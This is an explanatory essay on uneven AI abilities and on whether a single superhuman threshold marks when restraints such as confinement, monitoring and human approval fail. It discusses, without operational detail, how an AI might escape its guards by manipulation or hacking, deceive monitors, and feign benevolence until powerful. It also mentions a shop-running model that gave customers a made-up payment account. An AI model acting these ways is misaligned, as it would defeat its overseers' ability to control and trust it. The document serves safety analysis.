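# Uneven AI capabilities and the idea of a single superhuman threshold

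## What it means to say an AI outgrows its restraints

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems put limits around them in case they behave badly. They run a model on computers with no internet connection, give it few permissions, record what it does, and have a person approve any risky step before the model takes it. A familiar worry is that these limits hold while the AI is weaker than the people in charge of it, or roughly their equal, but fail once it becomes much smarter than they are.

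That worry treats ability as a single quantity, like height. The AI starts below the people who restrain it, catches up, and then far exceeds them. Present systems fit this picture badly, because they far exceed skilled humans at some tasks and fall short of them at others. People disagree about whether the picture is still good enough to plan by, and three terms help in following the dispute. An *overseer* is the person or team, with or without tools, that checks an AI system and can stop it. The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between the system and its overseer. The *superhuman threshold* is the supposed level of ability above which an AI exceeds humans and people expect restraints to fail.

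### Four kinds of restraint

A *restraint* is any limit on what an AI can do that comes from its surroundings rather than from changes to the model itself. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore does not count as a restraint.

Confinement limits the channels between the system and the world. The developer runs the model in an isolated environment, with no outside connections or only a few narrow ones, so that its output stays there until somebody transfers it out. A completely isolated model can do little work, so developers who want work from it usually leave some connections open. Confinement is then only as effective as the control over those connections.

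Limited access applies to a system that is connected to other systems. Its operators grant it only the permissions its job requires. For example, it may be able to read a database but not change it, or to spend money only up to a fixed sum. The system can still do harm with the permissions it has, but the limits cap the damage.

Monitoring means that the overseer, or software working for the overseer, watches the system's outputs and actions for signs of trouble. It prevents harm only if someone recognises a sign and acts on it in time. With human approval, the system proposes an action and does not carry it out until a person agrees. This is slow, and it protects people only as far as the approver understands the proposal.

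Confinement and limited access depend mostly on how well engineers have built a boundary. Monitoring and approval depend much more on people's judgement, so they face a different problem from confinement and limited access when overseers cannot follow what an AI is doing. Developers commonly combine all four methods.

### The argument for goals over restraints

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against relying on any of these restraints in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length design document from the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). His rule was that no solution for building a safe AI may depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. He wrote that such solutions might do very well for a while but would "fail utterly in the long term".

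He reasons that an AI that can redesign itself, add hardware and run faster than a brain may quickly go far past human level. Any safeguard that assumes a weaker AI would then stop working at a time nobody knows in advance. The AI's own goals could last, provided that it keeps them as it changes, so he concludes that the work should go into those goals.

The idea that an AI outgrows its restraints partly reflects a choice of safety margin. Yudkowsky compared this choice to planning a toll bridge. A cautious investor assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Like the engineer, he assumed an AI that nobody can forcibly constrain and that could probably hide hostile thinking if it tried. Such assumptions help a designer decide what to prepare for, but they are poor evidence of when, or whether, a given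 restraint would fail. However, he treated an extremely rapid rise to superintelligence as both something to prepare for and the most likely course of events.

Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put the same idea in terms of preferences. They rejected adding a conscience module that restrains an AI against its own wishes, and proposed looking for an AI that wants the right things to begin with. They gave the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill, because he does not now want to kill. An AI with good goals would likewise protect those goals when it upgraded itself. They also explained why goals might be easier to check than behaviour. Nobody could tell by inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it would beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but an inspection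 might show that it searched for winning positions. This hope concerned software whose workings people can read, and it carries over less easily to today's neural networks, which nobody writes line by line.

The debate about confinement applied the argument to sealed boxes. In a 2002 dialogue, Yudkowsky wrote that a sealed box "might work" for a "dumber-than-human AI" but would not hold a "transhuman" one, because the people guarding the box are not secure either. He supported the claim with role-played tests between people, but called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". People who worried about AI nevertheless came to use "you can't box something smarter than you" as a stock answer to newcomers who suggested confinement.

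### The useful middle period

Over the past decade or so, another answer has become common among safety researchers, which is that restraints may not hold an arbitrarily capable AI but do not have to. There may be a period when AI systems are capable enough to do valuable work but not to overcome their restraints. Developers could use that period to have AI systems do safety research, including research on how to give later systems good goals. The restraints would need to last only until that work is done.

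In her conference talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, gave one reason to think it could be a long time before AI outgrows its restraints. If AI stays uneven, human-AI teams may remain valuable for quite a while, since the humans can cover for the machine where it is weak. She thought this was probably a good sign for approaches that use some AI systems to contain and monitor others that might not share our aims. She called these implications tentative.

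The value of the middle period depends partly on how fast AI improves. If an AI can go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks or hours, as Yudkowsky asked designers to assume in 2001, there is hardly any time to use that period. Yudkowsky and colleagues similarly argued in 2010 that the first AI with humanlike research ability might reach superintelligence before people could develop adequate safety measures. They added that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, in which case even a long record of good conduct under restraint would be little evidence that it was safe.

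The usefulness of the middle period, before AI outgrows its restraints, also depends on the order in which skills arrive. If AI becomes good at safety research before it gains the skills to defeat its restraints, the period is very useful. If the skills arrive in the opposite order, the period may end before anyone benefits. Toner argued along these lines that people should push hard now on automated safety research and on defences against cyberattack and disease, in the hope that these become some of AI's strengths, rather than wait for AI to improve at everything.

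### What "much smarter" leaves open

Yudkowsky accepted that methods relying on limited intelligence might work well in the short term, and defenders of the middle period accept that it may end. The two sides disagree about how long it lasts and what can get done in it. Both need some way to say when it is over, and they usually describe an AI at that point as "much smarter than its overseers", "transhuman", or "superintelligent".

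To judge whether an AI has outgrown its restraints, one must specify a task and a *human baseline*, the human performance against which the AI is measured. The choice of baseline makes a large difference, because the same program may beat an average adult, lose to an expert, and lose badly to a committee of experts with good software. The overseers of an advanced AI would presumably be closer to the committee, and their software might include other AIs.

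Toner described a shop that a Claude model ran in the offices of Anthropic, its developer. The model chose stock, set prices and chatted with customers, which would have looked astonishing a few years earlier. It also showed little interest in an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, sometimes told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, and sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost. It is not useful to ask whether the model was smarter than the employees who were teasing it, because it knew more facts than they did but was also easier to cheat.

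Many forecasts skip this step. Toner's example was a chart by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, which runs a straight line up from "preschooler" for the early language model GPT-2, through "smart high schooler" for GPT-4, to an automated AI researcher. The vertical axis compares models to people at successive stages of education, so it can show only one kind of ability. Nick Bostrom's well-known definition of superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Because this definition requires superiority nearly everywhere, it avoids the problem of uneven abilities but leaves open what happens to restraints when an AI is ahead in half the domains.

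### The jagged frontier

The usual name for this unevenness comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), a study of management consultants first circulated in 2023. Dell'Acqua and colleagues proposed that AI ability has a boundary that does not follow human ideas of difficulty, so tasks that look equally hard to a professional can fall on opposite sides of it.

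In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, Mollick compared the limits of an AI's abilities to a fortress wall, with some towers jutting far out into the countryside and other stretches folding back towards the keep. The AI can do whatever lies inside the wall, but the wall is invisible. A user who sees that the AI writes a good sonnet will therefore expect it to manage a poem of exactly 50 words. GPT-4, the model at the time, could not do that reliably because it handled text in fragments that do not match words.

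The experiment included 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of its individual-contributor consultants. Each first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with the April 2023 version of GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training in how to prompt it. About half the consultants worked through 18 small tasks on launching a new shoe, which pretests had shown GPT-4 could handle. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Human graders gave their work an average of 5.7 out of ten without the training and 5.9 with it, compared with 4.4 for consultants without AI.

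The other half got a business problem that combined figures with interview notes, which the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would go wrong without human guidance. Of the consultants working alone, 84% reached the correct answer, against 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the training. The AI-assisted answers nevertheless scored higher for coherence, which might matter to anyone who has to approve an AI's proposals.

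The study has limits as evidence about the capability gap. It compared consultants who used GPT-4 with consultants who did not, so it did not measure GPT-4 against the consultants directly. The researchers chose tasks on either side of the boundary, so the result shows that such pairs exist but not how common they are. Mollick reported that finding a task on the far side was hard even then. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its 2023 boundary is out of date. The study's lasting contribution is the concept of a *jagged profile*, a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that differs sharply from the human pattern.

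The observation that AI abilities are uneven dates back at least to 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that it is comparatively easy to get a computer to perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, and extremely hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. It follows a general rule that abstract reasoning is easy for computers while sensing and moving are hard. The jaggedness that Dell'Acqua and colleagues described occurs within ordinary office work, where workers have no such rule for telling which tasks AI will find easy.

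The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review) that one skill often predicts similar skills in humans but not in AI. How far this is true of AI is an empirical question, and there is a good deal of data on it. If she is right, an overseer who sees an AI fail at something simple can infer little about whether it is also weak in the areas where weakness would be reassuring.

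### A chess engine under restraint

Chess is the clearest example of machines far surpassing every human at one thing. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in their 1997 match, and a free program on an ordinary phone would now beat any grandmaster. Nobody worries about containing such a program, because it only takes a position and returns a move. Its skill at chess would not help it escape a machine with no network connection. It uses no permissions, so denying them would not change how it plays. A monitor can confirm from the record that it has done nothing except return moves.

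A grandmaster asked to approve each of a chess engine's moves will often be unable to tell the best move from one slightly worse. The grandmaster can still reject a move or switch the engine off, but approval is almost useless as a check on the quality of the chess. In chess, the worst result is a lost game. In a field where a bad proposal can do wider harm, such as changes to a power station's software, human approval loses most of its purpose if the approver cannot judge the proposals.

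Someone who believes in a superhuman threshold can accept all of this, because the engine is narrow by design and the threshold concerns systems with broad ability. But they then need to explain how much breadth is needed and in which skills. There are three current answers. The first is that the capability gap is in effect a single quantity, because abilities rise together closely enough that an AI far ahead in general will soon be ahead in whatever its restraints depend on. The second is that no single scale ranks an AI against a human, so "smarter than its overseers" has no definite meaning until somebody names the task. The third comes from Kaj Sotala, a researcher who has written on paths to AI catastrophe. He gives each skill its own danger level, and calls a skill a *crucial capability* if an AI that has enough of it is dangerous whatever its other skills.

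## The case for treating the gap as one quantity

People who treat the capability gap as one quantity generally accept that AI systems are uneven, but they argue that the unevenness will matter less over time because the skills are linked or because a strong system can repair its own weaknesses. Their arguments vary widely, and some don't rely on a single scale of ability.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

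The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

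Good added the proviso that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which writers who quote the passage often omit. He expected people to learn from the machine itself how to control it, rather than trust limits they devised on their own.

Good's definition requires a machine to surpass people in every intellectual activity, but his argument depends only on its ability to design machines. A machine that designed better machines than people can but wrote poor novels would not meet the definition, yet it could still start an intelligence explosion. In the same paper, Good recognized that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people were more imaginative.

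### A score for any agent

To say how far ahead a machine is, rather than merely that it is ahead, one needs a measure. The best-known attempt at one that covers people, animals and machines alike comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and found a common core, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

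$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The score $\Upsilon$ (the Greek letter upsilon) is a weighted sum of how well an agent does in every environment. The terms have these meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. The rewards define the goal.
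- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

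The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. An agent that assumes the world is simple until it learns otherwise will tend to score well.

Each agent gets a single real number that does not depend on how other agents perform, so in principle one could place a chess computer, a person and a future AI on the same scale. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and the program can do nothing in the others. It scores below a crude learner that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought and usually repeats the best one. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, which weighs every possible environment and always picks the action with the greatest expected reward.

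Nobody can compute the score either, because no program can calculate $K$ for every environment. Legg and Hutter accepted this and presented the formula as a definition that practical tests might approximate. They acknowledged that the choice of reference computer can change which of two agents ranks higher, though they expected the effect to be minor for very capable agents. They did not know where humans would fall, and suggested that people might score no better than some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory information. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, without which the weights lose their justification.

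The formula is also limited as a guide to restraints. Reward in any environment cannot exceed 1, so an agent that fails completely in one environment loses at most that environment's weight. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of about one part in 10^30, and a real computer network and the people who run it would surely take far more than 100 bits. Two agents could therefore have almost identical scores even if only one of them could get past a particular team of overseers. Legg and Hutter showed that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones, but a restraint might depend on one of the complex environments in which the agent does badly.

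### Steering across domains

In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky called intelligence efficient cross-domain optimization, so his version concerns how widely a mind can act. Optimization here means steering the future towards outcomes the agent prefers, and he measured its strength by how small a target the agent hits. An agent that reliably gets an outcome from the best quarter of all possibilities exerts two bits of optimization, because a quarter is two halvings. He measured intelligence by dividing this power by the resources the agent used.

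Cross-domain ability matters most for restraints, because an agent with a wider range of abilities can defeat a specialist without being better at its specialty. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a human who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Kasparov lost to Deep Blue at chess, but if he could have used any means, he could have knocked the computer off the table, which Deep Blue had no way to foresee or resist. Similarly, a person with time to prepare can defeat a tiger by feeding it poisoned meat.

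Believers in a superhuman threshold can answer the chess engine example by saying that breadth of ability is itself the quantity. People today can switch off a chess engine because they act in domains that it cannot represent. Believers worry about an AI that has the same advantage over its overseers and would get around a restraint in a way the restraint's designers had not considered.

However, Yudkowsky also wrote that when two equally intelligent minds compete, the one with more resources usually wins. Restraints work largely by limiting an AI's hardware, permissions and contacts, while its overseers have plenty of all three. The argument is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how large a lead in intelligence would outweigh that disadvantage, and his definition does not supply one. The economist Robin Hanson objected at the time to dividing by resources. He thought it better to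 ask how a system's output on a particular task changes with each of its inputs, and he doubted that anyone knew how to extend the idea of IQ to arbitrary systems.

### Turning one lead into others

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six strategically important tasks rather than using a single scale. He said that a system that excels sufficiently at one of these tasks has the corresponding superpower. He argued that if we learned a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would not know what it could do, and it might be only a bundle of programs for answering test questions.

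| Superpower | Skills involved | What it could bring |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving thought | Greater intelligence for the system itself |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting | Distant goals, even against clever opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Human helpers, possibly including its own guards |
| Hacking | Finding and using flaws in computer security | Computing power, money, a way out of confinement |
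| Technology research | Designing and modelling new technologies | Military force, surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Skilled intellectual work | Wealth, and the influence and hardware it buys |

Bostrom argued that an AI could use one of these powers to get the rest. A system that is good enough at improving AI can give itself whatever skills it lacks, including empathy and political sense. He therefore thought an early system might resemble a clever but socially awkward engineer, but warned against assuming that a mature one would. A system skilled at strategy might gain the other powers by getting human researchers to improve it. *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion in an online reading group on the book, gives other examples. An AI with great powers of persuasion could recruit AI researchers, and one that was good at hacking or business could raise the money to pay them.

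Bostrom thought that building a machine with any one of the superpowers was probably as hard as building one with general human ability. But he left open whether a system might have some of them but lack others for a significant time. He could imagine an engineering AI that invented revolutionary technology and had no other talents, although he suspected that real engineering would require broader abilities, such as understanding what its users wanted.

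The conversion argument is plausible for an AI that is free to act. It is weaker for an AI under restraint, because each conversion takes time and also resources or access that the restraint withholds. An AI can't improve itself without computing power and experiments, however good its plan, and it can't recruit people without contact with them.

Developers may remove this obstacle themselves by assigning an AI to AI research, as many of them intend to do. They would then supply the hardware and carry out the conversion for it. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes current systems as "spikey", with serious weaknesses, and in the same sentence puts them closer to 80% than to 20% of the way to an AI researcher. That estimate reduces an uneven set of abilities to a single distance from AI research, the skill from which Bostrom expected all the others to follow.

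### Chalmers's correlation premise

In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's reasoning into an argument with numbered premises. He used AI for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. The mouse comparison requires more than a ranking, since it compares the distance between two minds with the distance between two others.

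Chalmers noted that AI+ and AI++ make no sense unless intelligence is a real property that one can compare between systems. He at first assumed a measure that gives every system a value, then showed how to make his argument without one. The argument needs only a self-amplifying capacity that correlates with the other capacities people care about. A capacity is self-amplifying if a system with more of it can create systems with still more, and skill at designing AI is the obvious candidate.

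This is probably the most defensible form of the one-quantity view. It allows an AI any profile of abilities, provided that one self-amplifying skill raises the others. The view then depends heavily on the premise about correlation. If persuasion or planning closely follows design skill, restraints that depend on overseers out-thinking the AI will fail soon after design skill takes off. If the correlation is loose, the AI could be an extraordinary engineer and a mediocre schemer for a long time.

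How fast this goes depends on how much each generation improves on the last. Chalmers gave an example in which both intelligence and speed grow. Each machine takes two years of its own thinking time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first step takes two calendar years, the next takes one, then six months, and the whole series adds up to four years. Seven steps nearly double the starting intelligence and take just under four years. Chalmers said that physical limits would end the series at some point. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), David Thorstad argued that such reasoning rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom had overcome the case for doubt.

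Chalmers also qualified each premise with "absent defeaters". He defined defeaters as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as disasters and active prevention. A restraint that kept an AI from building its successor would be a defeater, so his conclusion does not by itself imply that restraints fail.

### Before and after

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. As Steven Adler's review presents the argument, the threshold separates a time when the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals from a time when it must never try to kill everyone because it would succeed. Engineers can test their methods only before the threshold, but the methods have to work after it, on the first try.

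A common reply is that AI improves gradually, so engineers will meet each new difficulty in a mild form first. One defender of the argument answered this in a comment on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a LessWrong post. The defender argued that people can learn from their failures before the threshold, but a failure after it kills the people who would have learned from it. A method developed before the threshold still has to work after it, however gradual the transition.

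That answer succeeds against the reply about gradual progress without assuming a single scale of ability. An AI is past the threshold if at least one thing it could do would succeed, so two AIs with quite different strengths could both be past it. The threshold depends on people's defences as much as on the AI, so better security moves it.

Unevenness does affect how much engineers can learn in time. If skills arrive one by one, an AI might be able to deceive a monitor years before it could do anything catastrophic with that ability, so engineers would see a real failure of monitoring and survive it. If all the dangerous skills arrive together, engineers would have no such failure to learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is therefore most worrying when the capability gap behaves like one quantity. When it does not, the argument still applies to whatever combination of skills comes last.

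### A definition that an AI meets last

Public statements about superintelligence usually define it across all skills. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), released by the Future of Life Institute, describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, similarly describes general AI as matching human performance at all tasks and superintelligence as going far beyond it.

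A definition of this kind is a minimum. Let $d_i$ be the AI's lead over the best human at task $i$, with a negative value where the AI is behind. The AI is superintelligent when the smallest of these leads is large enough:

$$\min_i d_i > m$$

Here $m$ is the margin that counts as "significantly". The result depends only on the AI's worst skill. "Essentially all" allows a few exceptions, but the result still depends on one of its weakest skills.

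Defeating a restraint normally takes fewer skills than the definition covers. A *route* is a combination of skills that would together be enough to defeat a given restraint. An AI's smallest lead among the skills on one route is at least as large as its smallest lead among all skills. The definition therefore marks the last level at which one might expect restraints to fail, since an AI that meets it has at least the required margin on every skill in every route and may have had that margin on some routes for years.

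The delay is harmless in the Statement itself, which asks governments to forbid attempts to build such a system before it exists. It causes trouble when people take the same definition as the sign that restraints are about to fail. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses a slightly lower bar in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes a system that is, "in terms of pure intelligence", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across *most* relevant fields. An AI could meet that bar while still being weak in several fields.

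### Three claims inside the view

The arguments above combine three different claims, and people who accept one often talk as though they had established all of them.

On the shared-cause view, abilities rise together because the same thing drives them, such as more computing power or better general learning. Human abilities tend to go together, though Mitchell doubted that the same is true of AI. Even a perfect shared cause would leave some unevenness, because skills can pass the human level at different times. Suppose one variable fully determines every skill, and AI passes the best humans at hacking when the variable reaches 60 and at long-term planning when it reaches 100. The two events are four years apart if the variable grows by 10 a year, and one year apart if it grows by 40 a year.

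Bostrom argues for conversion, the claim that an AI with a large lead in one skill can use it to gain the others. Good's and Chalmers's arguments rely on a special case in which the first skill is designing AI. The claim does not depend on the skills having risen together in the past, but the AI, or someone acting for it, must have the means to carry out the conversion.

Coverage is the claim that above some level an AI has no weakness left that an overseer could use. If that level is "superintelligent", meaning better than humans at every cognitive task, coverage is true by definition and doesn't help predict when an AI will reach it. The claim is substantive if the level is defined another way, such as by a high average score or superiority in most fields. The writer Kevin Kelly, who denies that intelligence has a single scale, would reject the idea of such a level.

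The familiar conclusion about restraints has two parts, which rest on different claims. The first is that restraints will eventually fail. This requires coverage only of the skills needed for one route past the restraint. Shared cause and conversion are separate reasons to expect coverage, so someone could reject one and keep the other. The claim also requires that superior skill be enough to defeat the restraint, which is clearer when the restraint is human approval than when it is a machine's lack of any connections.

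The other part is that restraints will hold until the AI is much smarter overall. Coverage doesn't support this, because it describes only an AI that is already far ahead. The second part needs the skills to share a cause tight enough that no route's skills arrive long before the rest. Conversion counts against it. If an AI can turn one outstanding skill into all the others, the danger begins when the first such skill pulls ahead, and the AI may still be worse than its overseers at most things then. Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument therefore has a reason to watch the AI's strongest convertible skill, and should not feel safe because its average or weakest skill is still below the human level.

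## The case that intelligence has no single scale

Writers who treat the capability gap as one quantity disagree about how it will grow, but they assume that a machine can be smarter than a person. Some critics reject this assumption. They argue that minds differ in too many ways to be ranked on a single scale, so there is no human level for an AI to pass and therefore no superhuman threshold.

### Kelly's objection

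Kelly (2017) made the best-known version of this argument in *The AI Cargo Cult*, a WIRED essay he also published on his website, The Technium, as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He listed five assumptions behind the fear of an AI takeover and answered each with what he called a heresy. The first was that intelligence has many dimensions, which makes "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept".

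Kelly compared the usual picture of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, with fish near the bottom, mammals higher up and people at the top. Biologists have given up the ladder because every living species comes from an equally long line of successful reproduction, so a cockroach is as evolved as a person. Kelly thought people should stop ranking minds this way too. If intelligence were one dimension, it should be possible to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence, but he knew of no evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do, and a calculator is far better than people at arithmetic.

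He also argued that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. He expected AI systems to exceed people in many dimensions, but no single system to beat people at everything they do. He pointed out that 200 years after the industrial revolution, some machines outrun people and others outlift them, but no one machine beats an average person at every physical task.

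The argument from trade-offs is weaker than the argument from dimensions. A trade-off limits what a designer can achieve with fixed resources, but a design with far more resources could still be better at everything. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a data centre can use millions of times as much. A specialist chess engine may always beat a general AI at chess, but it also beats the people overseeing the AI. Recent developments also count against Kelly's argument. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) identifies the wide range of contexts in which a single system can now perform as what has changed with recent models.

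Another of Kelly's heresies is that thinking alone does not produce discoveries, because someone has to run experiments, and nobody can speed up the metabolism of a living cell. This is a reason to doubt a sudden intelligence explosion, but it does not show that an AI cannot surpass people. Kelly ended by saying he could be wrong and someone might yet discover a universal measure of intelligence.

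### Felten's centre fielder

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied the same year in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He noted that superintelligence could still arrive even if all five heresies were true, because an AI only has to outperform people, which doesn't require thinking like them or improving without limit.

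Felten then separated two claims that Kelly had treated as one. The first is that intelligence has many dimensions, and Felten left open whether this will be true of machines. The second is that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless, which he said was incorrect. His example was the centre fielder in baseball, who has to run, throw, tell balls from strikes, and hit with accuracy and power. These are different skills, but every major league centre fielder is vastly better at the position than Felten because each is far better than he is at all of them.

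A reader objected in the comments that people know the component skills of a centre fielder and can measure them, and asked whether they understand intelligence equally well. The objection is fair because Felten's comparison works only with a list of skills.

Felten also conceded much to Kelly about the future. He wrote that if machine intelligence remains multidimensional, machines will surpass people "not at a single point in time, but gradually", in one dimension after another. On this account, it makes sense to call an AI smarter than people once the process ends, but there may be no particular moment when it became so.

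### Larger than a human

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) is a parody of arguments like Kelly's, dated 1 April, a few weeks before his essay appeared. It contains seven proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a person.

"On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines" argues in its second proof that "human-level largeness" has no meaning. The phrase might refer to height, volume, weight, or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. There are infinitely many such measures, and people who talk about supersized machines have never said which one they mean. The paper concludes that any future machine will be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others, "just as they are today". According to a footnote, lamp posts exceed human size only in "narrow dimensions".

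The joke works because its premise is true and its conclusion is absurd. Size has many measures, but we can call a container ship larger than a person without choosing one, because the ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier. An argument of the same form about intelligence must therefore also be invalid.

The parody does not show that AI will come to exceed people as a ship does. The measures of size go together because an object stretched in every direction gains volume and, if solid, weight. Mental skills may not be linked in this way, in which case an AI could remain like the lamp post, far beyond people in some respects and behind them in others.

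### Dominance

Felten's centre fielder and the container ship both rely on what decision theorists call *dominance*. One option dominates another if it is better on every dimension. Suppose that an AI scores $a_i$ on skill $i$ and a human overseer scores $h_i$, and that someone combines the skills into one number using positive weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. The AI's overall lead is

$$L = \sum_i w_i\,(a_i - h_i)$$

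If the AI is ahead on every skill, every term in the sum is positive, and so is $L$, whatever the weights. If the AI is ahead on some skills and behind on others, the sign of $L$ depends on the weights. Putting nearly all the weight on one skill makes either the AI or the overseer come out ahead, depending on which is better at that skill.

An AI might score 90 out of 100 at coding and 40 at long-term planning, while its overseer scores 60 at both.

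| Weight on coding | Weight on planning | AI | Overseer | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 75 | 60 | AI |
| 50% | 50% | 65 | 60 | AI |
| 40% | 60% | 60 | 60 | Neither |
| 30% | 70% | 55 | 60 | Overseer |

The AI and the overseer are the same in every row. The AI is "smarter" if coding counts for more than 40% of the total and "less smart" if it counts for less. Even equal weights are not neutral, because the result depends on the marking scale. If the examiner marks planning out of 200 instead of 100, the AI's planning score becomes 80 and the overseer's 120, and the overseer then leads by 90 to 85 under equal weights.

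Suppose instead that the AI improves at planning until it scores 65 on the original scale. It now dominates the overseer, with a higher score on both tests. Its total lies between 65 and 90 whatever the weights, above the overseer's 60. Re-marking either test can't put the AI behind, because re-marking doesn't change who did better on that test.

Dominance determines who is ahead, but the size of the lead still depends on how the skills are weighted. In the improved case, the AI leads by almost 30 points if coding gets nearly all the weight and by about 5 if planning does. The claim that restraints fail when an AI is *much* smarter also depends on the size of the lead. The AI's overall lead can't be smaller than its smallest lead on any one skill, so it is large under all weights only if it is large on every skill. The usual definition of superintelligence requires a large lead on every skill,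 but it must also specify what counts as large on each task.

People who choose between options on several criteria have long faced the same difficulty. *Aggregation functions on n-dimensional ordered vectors equipped with an admissible order* (2021), a paper on group decisions, reports 15 different rankings for a single problem and no mathematical reason to prefer any of them. It still lists dominance as a property of a good method, meaning that an option must rank higher if every expert rates it higher on every criterion. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) discusses a related result by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no method of merging several complete rankings into one can always meet a short list of reasonable requirements. One response is to accept a partial order, which ranks two options only when one dominates the other. A partial order would not rank the AI that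 scores 90 and 40 as smarter or less smart than its overseer.

### Strange intelligence

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that no set of weights is correct. They build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider. Their position contradicts a possible defense of the single scale, that correct weights exist but researchers have yet to find them.

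They call the view they argue against the "linear model of intelligence". It holds that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. "Linear" refers to the ranking, not the speed of progress. People who predict exponential growth in intelligence also rely on the linear model, because they need a single scale on which to measure that growth. On this model, AI starts out narrow, reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about the human level, and goes on to superintelligence.

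Chilson and Schwitzgebel make three complaints about "human-level" as a mark on a scale of intelligence. First, it shifts, as when people stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines had mastered it. Second, it is vague, because any formula for combining strengths and weaknesses will have rivals that are about as plausible and might give the same system a very different score. They think this problem remains even if the formula penalizes serious incompetence at an important task. Third, it may be unprincipled, since it treats what one species happens to do well as the standard for all minds. People learn languages easily but have tiny working memories and do arithmetic slowly. *The Relativity of AGI (2026)* adds that there is no fixed "human" for the comparison, because people differ so much in upbringing, education and access to tools.

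These problems would shrink if performance in many areas depended on a real, measurable general ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one exists. Human vision, for example, takes extremely complex processing, and they see no reason to think it forms a natural unit with skill at word puzzles. A definition of general intelligence that leaves out vision would exclude much of what minds do, but one that includes it would be an invented composite, which someone else could just as well put together differently.

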